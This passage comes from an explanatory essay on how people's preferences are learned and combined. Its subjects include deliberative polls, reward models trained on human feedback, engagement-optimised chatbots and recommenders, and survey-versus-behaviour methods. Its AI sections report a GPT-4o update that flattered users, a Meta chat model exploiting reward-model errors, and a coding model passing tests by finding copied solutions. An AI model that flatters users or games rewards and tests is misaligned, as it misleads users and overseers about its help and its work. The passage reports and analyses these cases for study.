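| Chance | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. By the dominance rule, people should choose the first. In the last row, however, someone who chose the first gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. In a 1992 experiment with the same structure and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

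Herweg and colleagues left out the silly rules, which they thought made the real ones look more attractive, and let everyone reconsider all their choices instead of only the conflicting ones. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if she kept it and ended up rejecting the axiom. About 70% of the violations that met either definition were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance, so even in the example above, people may have violated dominance by mistake more often than from a wish to avoid regret.

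A learner can therefore treat a revised choice as a corrected mistake when the principle is simple and the person can see the conflict. Someone who picks tea when offered tea, coffee and juice, but switches to coffee when the juice runs out, will probably agree that they made a mistake. The evidence on independence is too weak to justify correcting people's choices just because they approved of the principle in the abstract.

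### A weekend in Dallas

Political questions give people more to reflect on than lotteries do, including facts they don't know and arguments they have never heard. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy over a long weekend. In a deliberative poll like this one, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

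*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the weekend. Participants received briefing papers with arguments for and against 47 proposals. An advisory committee with differing views had checked the papers. Participants talked in groups of about 13 with a trained moderator, and put questions to panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They did not vote by show of hands or try to reach a consensus. At the end, everyone privately rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

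The parties had been far apart on 26 of the proposals and moved closer together on 20 of them. The table gives average ratings for five of the 26.

| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
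| Issue more visas for low-skilled workers | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

These are large changes for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while the control group's opinions hardly moved. Democrats became more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, so participants didn't simply move to the middle. On economic questions the average participant moved to the right, so the changes weren't always to the left either.

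Brandt would have wanted the facts to change participants' opinions, but they probably didn't do so alone. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls gave some people only the information, their opinions changed little or not at all. Discussion may have helped participants take the facts seriously. It may also have made it awkward to hold a harsh view of immigrants while sitting next to one, even with a private ballot at the end. Whether that second effect counts as reflection depends on whether one sees meeting the people a policy affects as a way of learning about the policy.

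The changes mostly didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). On average across the 26 polarised proposals, participants' opinions had moved most of the way back, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. Yet a year after the event, shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, against 3.8 in the control group. The researchers attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which they think the weekend prompted.

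They also argue that the reversion doesn't undermine the poll as a way of consulting the public. A government that wants to know what people think when the arguments are fresh should use the answers they gave on the Sunday, because afterwards people forget and go back to their usual friends and news. This defence is fair if people forgot the arguments, but poor if they kept thinking, heard good objections that nobody had raised in Dallas and changed their minds again. The researchers could have tested this at ten months by reminding half the participants of both sides' arguments before asking for their ratings. If those people had gone back to their Sunday answers, forgetting would have been the better explanation.

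### Reflecting with a machine

Bringing people to a hotel for a weekend of reflection is expensive, and several research groups have tried using AI to help people reflect more cheaply. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts statements the group might share, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

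In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and found them clearer and less biased. Participants' opinions also tended to converge. But the system looks for wording that a group will accept, and it doesn't supply or check facts. If everyone in a group holds the same false belief about crime, the system can produce a well-written statement of that belief. Convergence here is therefore weaker evidence of better-informed preferences than it would be in Dallas, where experts were available to correct people.

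In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect people's values instead of their opinions. A chatbot asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to divisive requests, such as one for advice about abortion. When someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they would pay attention to in making such a choice well, and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then read short stories about a person who had shifted from relying on one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When participants agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting network, called a moral graph, gives more weight to values that many arrows point to.

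This method doesn't need an adviser who has lived every life, because each participant judges only one step at a time. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest even though nobody had labelled these people experts. But the method relies heavily on the stories, and a good storyteller can make almost any change in values sound like growth. It would be reassuring if participants still favoured the same value when half of them read the story in reverse.

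*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) used reflective conversations to build a separate reward model for each person. In the first study, 21 people watched a blue character pick apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. They explained their verdicts on a few examples to a chatbot, which guessed what features they were using and suggested others. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives an example in which the chatbot guesses that a person cares whether the character stays in its own orchard, and asks her to consider whether it picks up garbage or steals apples.

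After the conversation, each person labelled 50 more scenes, 20 of which served as a test. A language model given the whole conversation predicted 68% of the test labels correctly, after adjusting for how common each label was, compared with 59% for a model given only the verdicts and explanations. In a second study, nine people judged what a driverless car should do when it couldn't avoid hurting somebody, and the figures were 65% and 53%. Including the reflective exchange therefore improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study and 12 in the second, but the second result comes from very few people and is only borderline significant.

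The participants differed widely about respect. They used 12 features between them, and only one pair used the same set. A conventional model trained on everybody's labels did no better than chance, so an average would have been useless. The participants agreed more about the car, and a simple model trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 79%, compared with 65% for the reflective system. For someone willing to label 30 scenes, labelling may be a better use of time than a conversation.

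A higher score also doesn't show that the conversation revealed what people already valued. Some participants said that the chatbot's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If a woman had never thought about garbage until the chatbot mentioned it, and then marked the character down for ignoring it, the system would predict her labels better because it had given her the idea. Only 7 of the 21 people, and one of the nine in the car study, went back to revise their first verdicts, so the chatbot probably didn't greatly change most people's views. Blair and colleagues could have checked this by collecting some labels before the conversation as well as after it.

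### Clarification or persuasion?

If a conversation clarifies what someone wants, her new preference should last well after the conversation ends. Of the studies above, only America in One Room had a long follow-up, and most of its opinion changes didn't last. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised their choices within a session of about an hour, and Blair and colleagues didn't retest anyone later. Even a lasting change doesn't prove that the conversation clarified what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues' Bob, whom an AI system led to believe conspiracy theories, might go on believing them for the rest of his life.

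The order in which people hear the arguments shouldn't matter much either. Suppose researchers give 1,000 people the same arguments about a new airport, and a random half hear the case against it first. If 60% of that half end up in favour, but only 40% of the other half do, then the order determined the conclusion of at least a fifth of people. The combined result, 50% in favour, would not show this.

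None of these studies ran that test on its participants' arguments. Nielsen and Rehbeck put their rules in random order but didn't argue for any of them. Herweg and colleagues describe other experiments in which the researchers argued against whatever lottery a person had chosen. People often kept their choices anyway, which at least shows that they weren't just agreeing with the last thing they had heard. America in One Room allows a similar check, because the organisers randomly assigned people to talk in about 40 small groups. If groups that started with similar opinions had ended far apart, a participant's considered view would have depended largely on who else was in the group.

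Researchers can also ask people whether they endorse the process that changed their minds. More than 90% of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. In the moral graph study, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. These answers deserve some weight, but they concern the fairness of the process, and a person can think a debate was fair and still regret how it changed her opinions. People may also fail to notice an influence on them, as Elster's fox did, or believe that it improved their understanding, as Bob presumably would.

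It would also help to ask people beforehand whether they would trust the conclusions they reach. The organisers of the next deliberative poll could tell those they invite that Republicans who attended the last one softened on immigration, and that participants moved to the right on the economy. Some people would refuse to come, or say in advance that they wouldn't trust the answers they gave at the end. But if Republicans and Democrats who knew all this still wanted to take part, and still stood by their conclusions a year later, it would be hard to say that anyone had talked them into those conclusions.

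## Which evidence do AI systems learn preferences from?

AI systems learn preferences mostly from people's quick reactions, and rarely from long deliberation. For example, a paid rater picks the better of two answers, a user taps a thumbs-up, or an engineer tells a coding assistant to undo its last change. Companies turn these reactions into numerical rewards and train their models to get higher rewards.

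### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her job to open a bakery. Answer A points out that her budget leaves out the rent. Answer B calls the plan brave and wishes her luck. A paid rater reads both answers and picks A.

Engineers combine this choice with thousands of others to train a reward model, which reads a conversation and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. They usually assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

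P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logit formula with γ fixed at 1. Suppose the reward model starts by scoring A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The formula then gives A a 31% chance of being picked, although the rater picked it. Training reduces a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of P, the probability given to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 1.17. Each step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − P, which starts at 0.69. If the two scores end up swapped, A's chance is 69% and the penalty is 0.37.

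The engineers then train the chatbot itself. It writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those the raters saw. After many rounds, the chatbot tends to mention the missing rent even in conversations that no rater has read.

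The rater's choice is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one, because she will never open the bakery and she gets paid whichever answer she picks. If she was following her employer's guidelines, her choice may not express a preference of her own at all. The comparison also leaves out her reason, so the reward model receives the same data whether she valued honesty or just disliked B's exclamation marks.

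Pooling many raters also hides disagreement. If 60% of raters pick A and 40% pick B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.4. The gap is the same whether every rater is nearly indifferent or six in ten care deeply about honesty and the other four care deeply about encouragement.

### What each signal is evidence of

Companies also train on other signals, which provide evidence of different things.

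| Signal | What it is evidence of | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' comparisons | Which answer better fits the guidelines, as the raters understand them | Haste, attractive formatting, raters' own tastes |
| Users' thumbs | Whether the users who responded were pleased at that moment | Flattery, and the silence of everyone else |
| Continued use | What holds people's attention | Habit and temptation |
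| Code that an engineer keeps or reverts | Whether the code seemed to do what the engineer wanted | Bugs that nobody has noticed yet |
| Written principles | What the people who wrote them endorse | Vague wording, and who was left out of the drafting |
| AI judges' verdicts | How another model applies the guidelines or principles | The judge's own errors |
| Checkable outcomes, such as software tests | Whether the result passes the check | Checks that miss part of what the person wanted |

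Written principles come closest to reflective preferences, because people draft and revise them with time to think. But a principle that requires a chatbot to be both honest and kind doesn't settle what it should say to the woman with the bakery, so a rater or another AI model still has to apply it. None of the signals directly measures welfare, since nobody checks a year later whether the advice left her better off.

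Companies say little about how they combine these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT with rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that users like, and that follow the Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a similar document for its models, called a constitution. OpenAI explains that the relative weights of the rewards shape the resulting model, but it doesn't give the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of ChatGPT's behaviour comes from its users' tastes and how much from the company's rules.

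### The chatbot that agreed too much

The weights became a problem on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This kind of behaviour is known as sycophancy, and OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

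For example, suppose the main reward gives 1.0 to the answer about the rent and 0.6 to the one that calls the plan brave, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward makes up 10% of the total, the answer about the rent wins by 0.92 to 0.62. If it makes up half, the same scores make the answer that calls the plan brave win by 0.7 to 0.6.

The company's checks didn't stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By Sunday the 27th it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version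 on Monday.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts the same ratings. The testers were more useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from that change alone. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

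### Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta used thumbs ratings more cautiously in a product that people use mainly for entertainment and companionship. Users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger can create AI characters and chat with them. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind the characters, with the stated goal of increasing engagement.

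The main reward came from trained annotators, who read a character's description and the conversation so far, then ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. Meta filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour replies just for their length or emojis.

The annotators often disagreed. In one experiment, three of them judged each pair of replies. Training a reward model on their judgments barely improved its accuracy at predicting a randomly chosen annotator's choice, from 59% to between 59% and 62%. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to between 71% and 73%. So the reward model learned something about which replies nearly everyone finds engaging, but much less about individual tastes.

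The evidence also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 did no better than chance on comparisons from live chats over the next three months. Meta had kept its guidelines for annotators largely the same, so the conversations had probably changed.

Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, such as reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used those two predictions only to help select training examples. The system wrote several replies to a real message, ranked them, and kept the best one for the next version to imitate. Nie and colleagues advise against training a chatbot directly to maximise such predictions, because they found several biases in the data.

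Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so predicted thumbs-ups favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters were thanking them and wishing them good night, which made flattery look valuable. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and requests for images, so a model could predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply. A user might also reward a poor reply because the earlier ones were good.

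### A week of engagement as the test of success

Meta judged each version by a week-long A/B test that measured breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth was the average share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all. Depth was the average amount of engagement among those who did, though Nie and colleagues don't specify whether that means messages, minutes or something else.

Depth can be misleading on its own. Suppose 50 people send 60 messages each and another 50 send 10 each, for an average of 35. If half of the light users stop using the product, the average among the remaining users rises to about 43. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

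Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on the one before. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%, although the reward model had predicted a big success. The reward model scored version 12's reply higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on messages from real users, but in only 43.7% on messages from Meta's internal testers.

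Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. The researchers now treat a score above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The 65% limit comes from a few releases, so other companies might need a different one, but it was sensible to watch for disagreement between the two scores.

Fixing the reward model may not be enough to remove a habit like this. When Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

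The characters improved in ways users would probably welcome. By version 8 they broke the instructions in their descriptions 5.8% of the time, down from 26.6% in version 2, and they refused reasonable requests less often. But a week of heavier use doesn't show whether people were glad to have used them more. The man with the phone would also have used his video app more in the week it became harder to stop using. Meta could learn more by asking users a month later whether they wished they had chatted more or less.

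### Rewarding what people watch

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou trains its recommender directly on what people watch, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). Raw viewing time would favour long videos, so the system compares each video with others of similar length that the same person has watched. Suppose a user watches 45 seconds of a one-minute video. If they watched 45 seconds or less of nine out of ten videos of similar length, the video scores 0.9. Videos in the top quarter of scores count as +1, videos the user marks with "dislike" count as −1, and the system ignores the rest.

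The OneRec team compared this reward with one from a reward model that combined several goals, and with a hybrid of the two. The table shows changes on the main Kuaishou app relative to the company's previous recommender.

| Change in | Reward model | Viewing behaviour | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
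| Videos forwarded to others | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

People spent about the same time in the app under all three, but used it quite differently. A researcher who saw only the first column might conclude that Kuaishou's users especially like commenting. The choice of reward therefore partly determines which preferences the platform later observes.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* presents viewing behaviour as a direct reflection of users' real preferences and a way to avoid exploiting a reward model's errors. Using this behaviour does remove one source of error, because the system no longer needs a second model to predict how people will react. But viewing time is only a proxy for preference. A user's fourteenth video of the night, which started while he was thinking about going to bed, can receive the same +1 as one he looked forward to all day. Because each score is a rank within his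 own history, some videos will score highly even if he enjoys none of them.

Training on viewing behaviour can also change which videos people get the chance to like. In a further test of the full system, views of videos with few previous views fell by 45% on the main app.

### Reading engineers' reactions

Coding assistants can learn preferences from the people who have to use the code they write. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, describes training on conversations between a coding assistant and senior software engineers at the team's own company. An AI judge labelled each of the engineers' replies positive, negative or neutral. "No, revert it" is clearly negative, while accepting the work and moving on to a new request suggests approval. The judge had to cite the engineer's words as evidence and record separately whether the criticism was fair.

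Of the engineers' replies after their opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Engineers rarely praise code that works, so a system that relied on praise to learn would miss most of the assistant's successes. Their complaints were much clearer. More than half were about mistakes in carrying out the work, and about a fifth were about misunderstandings of the request.

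The team then trained a model to produce work more like what engineers had approved and less like what they had rejected. It solved 28.1% of a private set of programming tasks, compared with 14.8% for a model that imitated the same conversations without using the labels. On a well-known public set of software bugs, the figures were 59.8% and 54.2%.

An engineer's complaint about an assistant's code is better evidence than most thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings because she knows what the code is for and can run it. But it shows only that the assistant didn't do what she asked, and doesn't show whether the feature was worth building.

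Software tests capture only what somebody thought to check, even though they seem more objective. In some tasks the Qwen team examined, the tests checked something unrelated to the request, or passed only code that repeated a spelling mistake from the original. AI systems can also pass tests by cheating. In the team's training data, attempts in which the model found a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. After the team filtered out bad tasks and monitored how the model worked, the share of test problems it solved by such shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved without them rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

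### Feedback from people who press nothing

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to learn from how the other users behave.

AI systems can learn preferences from users' replies in conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. Users rarely praised the chatbot, and the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than other requests. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise chatbots for going along with improper requests, and some seemed to be encouraging the chatbot to break its rules. A company that rewarded its chatbot for responses that users praised would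 partly be training it to comply with improper requests.

Complaints show what a particular user wanted, but they are hard to use. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. A reward model scored the answer tailored to the complaint above the generic one only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Training on tailored answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

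Chang and colleagues tried using attention instead. They recruited 59 online workers to ask chatbots about unfamiliar topics, and recorded their mouse movements and, by webcam, where they looked. When people compared two answers side by side, a reward model given only the text identified the one they preferred about 55% of the time. Adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%. Mouse movements were especially informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

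These results suggest that the text of two competent answers is a poor guide to which one a given person will like. They also show how much a company could learn from people who have chosen not to give feedback. Someone who never rates an answer may be busy, or may prefer not to have their reactions recorded.

### Better work from a less popular assistant

Even a sincere rating from an attentive user can be a poor guide to how much an assistant helped. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft experiment in which 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working.

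For the first brief, a random half of the participants used an assistant that asked, before drafting anything, what message they wanted to convey, who would read the brief and what the reader should do. It then offered them choices about the analysis and structure. The others used an ordinary chat window with the same model. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

People with the demanding assistant wrote slightly better first briefs, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but they rated the assistant about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and found the task more demanding. Their second briefs were slightly better too, by 0.07 points, and their instructions to the AI were clearer.

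An AI judge produced the quality scores. Headings and other formatting affected its scores at first, so the researchers removed the formatting before the final scoring. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and found a larger advantage of 0.44 points, but they saw the original layout, which may have influenced them. The researchers did not preregister the study, so they had not publicly committed to their analysis in advance.

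The lower ratings may have been justified. The first brief took 28 minutes on average with the demanding assistant and 16 without it, and the improvement in quality was small. Someone who needs an adequate brief quickly could reasonably prefer the ordinary version. But the participants may also have overlooked some benefits. Three days later, Kewenig and colleagues asked them what they had written about, and 159 replied. Of those who had used the demanding assistant, 65% remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others.

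Training on these helpfulness ratings would push an assistant to ask fewer questions, as training on Meta's thumbs data would have. A company could reduce this problem by asking users for a second rating after their manager had read the brief. Users would then be judging the result as well as the effort, though far fewer would probably answer.

### Are these preferences values?

AI researchers often describe training on preferences as aligning a system with human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 9% relied on principles. Most (91%) didn't refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow, and only 29 gave the number of people who had rated the AI's answers.

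The first of these figures is rough, because the reviewers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Two people answering at random, each saying "no" 79% of the time, would agree 67% of the time. The reviewers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles. But Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and looked at work that cited them. This made the sample likely to include many papers that used preferences.

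In a 2022 paper quoted in the review, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that their method aligned a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly the company's raters and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

People's own explanations suggest that their preferences between AI responses are quite different from their values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed PRISM, the dataset in which people had stated their priorities and then rated AI responses. They used a language model to classify the reasons in people's written feedback, including only conversations in which people had been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the feedback attributed the preference to values. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual accuracy in 29.5% and fluency in 17.4%, and many people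 gave more than one reason.

If people had been choosing mainly by values, they should have mentioned values more often when the two responses expressed very different ones. They mentioned values in 5.7% of cases where the responses' values were most alike, and in only 10.4% where they differed most. The percentage was higher for responses in between.

The 11.4% probably understates the role of values. A woman who asks about abortion and calls one answer more helpful may mean that it took her concerns seriously, which the classifier could not detect. But a reward model gets even less information, because it usually sees only which answer she chose.

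The same position can also rest on different values. Yao and colleagues describe two people, one from Singapore and one from China, who both thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared most about accuracy, and the second about public safety and social order. A system that learned only their shared conclusion would have trouble predicting what each would say about a true report that might start a riot.

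The researchers therefore asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values at stake in specific situations and then write the response they thought right. An AI judge rated 95% of the responses as consistent with the stated values. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, the figure fell to 85%. People wrote their responses straight after ranking the values, so some consistency was to be expected.

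A general questionnaire about values was much less useful. It predicted which of two values a person would put first in a specific situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company that wants to know whether a rater puts honesty above encouragement should therefore ask her about specific situations, such as the woman with the bakery and a patient who has just received bad news.

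## How can evidence that disagrees be combined?

A railway company can estimate how much its passengers value a quiet carriage by studying ticket sales or by running a discrete choice experiment, in which passengers choose between imaginary tickets. If the two sources disagree, the company needs some idea of why before it combines them. It shouldn't simply average them, because careless answers need a different correction from answers that people adjust to please the interviewer.

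### The same tastes with different noise

Suppose ticket sales give a coefficient of 2 for a quiet seat and −0.1 for each extra dollar, while the survey gives 1 and −0.05. Both pairs imply that a quiet seat is worth $20, so passengers may have the same preference but answer the survey more erratically than they buy tickets.

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa turned this idea into a method in 1990. Researchers fit one set of trade-offs, β, to both sources, and multiply the survey's coefficients by a number μ that allows for its different level of noise:

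score in the market = β × features

score in the survey = μ × β × features.

Here β is 2 for quiet and −0.1 for price, and μ is 0.5. Researchers look for the β and μ that make both sets of choices together most probable. They give separate coefficients to anything that affects only one source, such as a habit of favouring trains in surveys.

The method is most useful when one source has gaps. If no train has a quiet carriage yet, the company can estimate only the price coefficient, −0.1, from ticket sales. Dividing the survey's price coefficient, −0.05, by this gives a μ of 0.5. Dividing the survey's coefficient for quiet, 1, by μ gives a market coefficient of 2. The company can then forecast how many passengers will pay for a quiet seat.

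| Extra charge | Forecast from the survey alone | Forecast after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 62% | 73% |
| $30 | 38% | 27% |

*Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) uses the method this way to include shared e-scooters and electric bikes, which appear only in its survey scenarios.

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada studied a Japanese rail route where four of the 26 daily trains had more comfortable carriages at no extra charge. These trains always sold out, so sales couldn't show how many people would use them if there were more. They combined data on travellers' actual trips with bus and car passengers' answers about what they would do if there were thirteen such trains a day. They forecast that running more of these trains would add 289,000 rail trips a year, or about 5%, while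 cutting the journey time by 10% would add only 12,000.

It isn't clear that the two sources reflected the same trade-offs, though. Business travellers' actual trips implied that they would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour, the survey answers implied 400, and the joint model gave 560. All three figures are imprecise, but the statistics that Morikawa and colleagues publish imply that forcing the sources to share trade-offs worsened the fit by more than chance would normally explain (p is about 0.003 on a standard test). That test is too strict here, because it treats several answers from one traveller as independent. The survey answers also came only from people who had gone by bus or car, who may value their time differently from other travellers.

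Correcting for noise can't remove a real difference in trade-offs. Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, studied 278 Iowa households that reported how often they had visited nearby wetlands and how often they would have gone if each trip had cost more. Price affected the actual trips more than twice as strongly as the hypothetical ones. The actual trips implied that the visits were worth about $100 on average beyond what people had spent on them, while the hypothetical trips implied $265. Both sources were about equally noisy, so adjusting for noise with μ hardly helped. A joint model that imposed the same tastes on both sources gave $197, but statistical tests rejected that model.

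The actual trips may not have been the better evidence, because the researchers had to estimate what each trip cost from distances and wages. Azevedo and colleagues observe that economists who trust behaviour will blame the survey for a result like this, while those who trust surveys will blame the cost estimates. A third group expects the sources to conflict and would use the $197 anyway. That is hard to defend without some reason to think the two sets of errors cancel out.

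A newer method uses people's answers only to sort them into types and doesn't assume shared tastes. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* by asking how much poor health leads older Americans to stop working. People in poor health may also never have liked working much, so comparing them with healthy people could mislead.

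Suppose poor health raises the chance of being out of work from 20% to 30% for keen workers, and from 50% to 60% for reluctant ones. If reluctant workers make up 80% of the people in poor health but only 20% of the healthy, the share out of work will be 28 percentage points higher among people in poor health than among the healthy, even though poor health raises each person's chance by only 10 points.

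In a 2016 survey, people under 65 estimated their chances of working in two years' time in different states of health. Even if those estimates are inaccurate, researchers can use them to group people who answered alike and compare what they actually did, as long as people who answer alike are also alike in whatever affects both their health and their work. Taken at face value, the answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual decisions implied a smaller effect, and grouping people by their answers changed it little. Méango and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias was the bigger problem here. Their method would fail if builders and clerks gave the same answers, because heavy work can damage people's health and also be harder to continue.

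### Choosing a signal to trust

Social media companies have many signals to combine, and no obvious way to weigh a click against a reply. One approach is to treat what a user values as a hidden variable and infer it from the signals. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this with Twitter notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They assumed that a user either valued a notification or didn't, and chose one signal as an "anchor", whose relation to value they took as known. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

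The company can use the button to estimate how far to trust clicks and replies, without asking users what they value. Suppose users press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value. If they click on 300 notifications and press the button on 10 of them, about 100 of the 300 were unwanted, so a notification that gets a click has about a 67% chance of being valued. If they reply to 100 and press the button on one, about 10 were unwanted, so a notification that gets a reply has about a 90% chance.

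This calculation goes wrong if clicking affects how often people press the button. On Twitter, people pressed it more often after opening a tweet, probably because they couldn't see what it was until they opened it. If people actually press the button for 20% of the unwanted notifications they click, ten presses imply only 50 unwanted notifications, and a click indicates an 83% chance that the person values the notification. The researchers' estimates changed greatly when they allowed for this effect.

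| What the user did | Chance of value, ignoring the link | Chance of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The model started from a 50% chance of value, so the middle column makes a click look like a sign of dislike. The last column is more believable, but it depends on rough guesses, including the assumption that users valued half of the notifications the algorithm chose and none of those Twitter sent at random.

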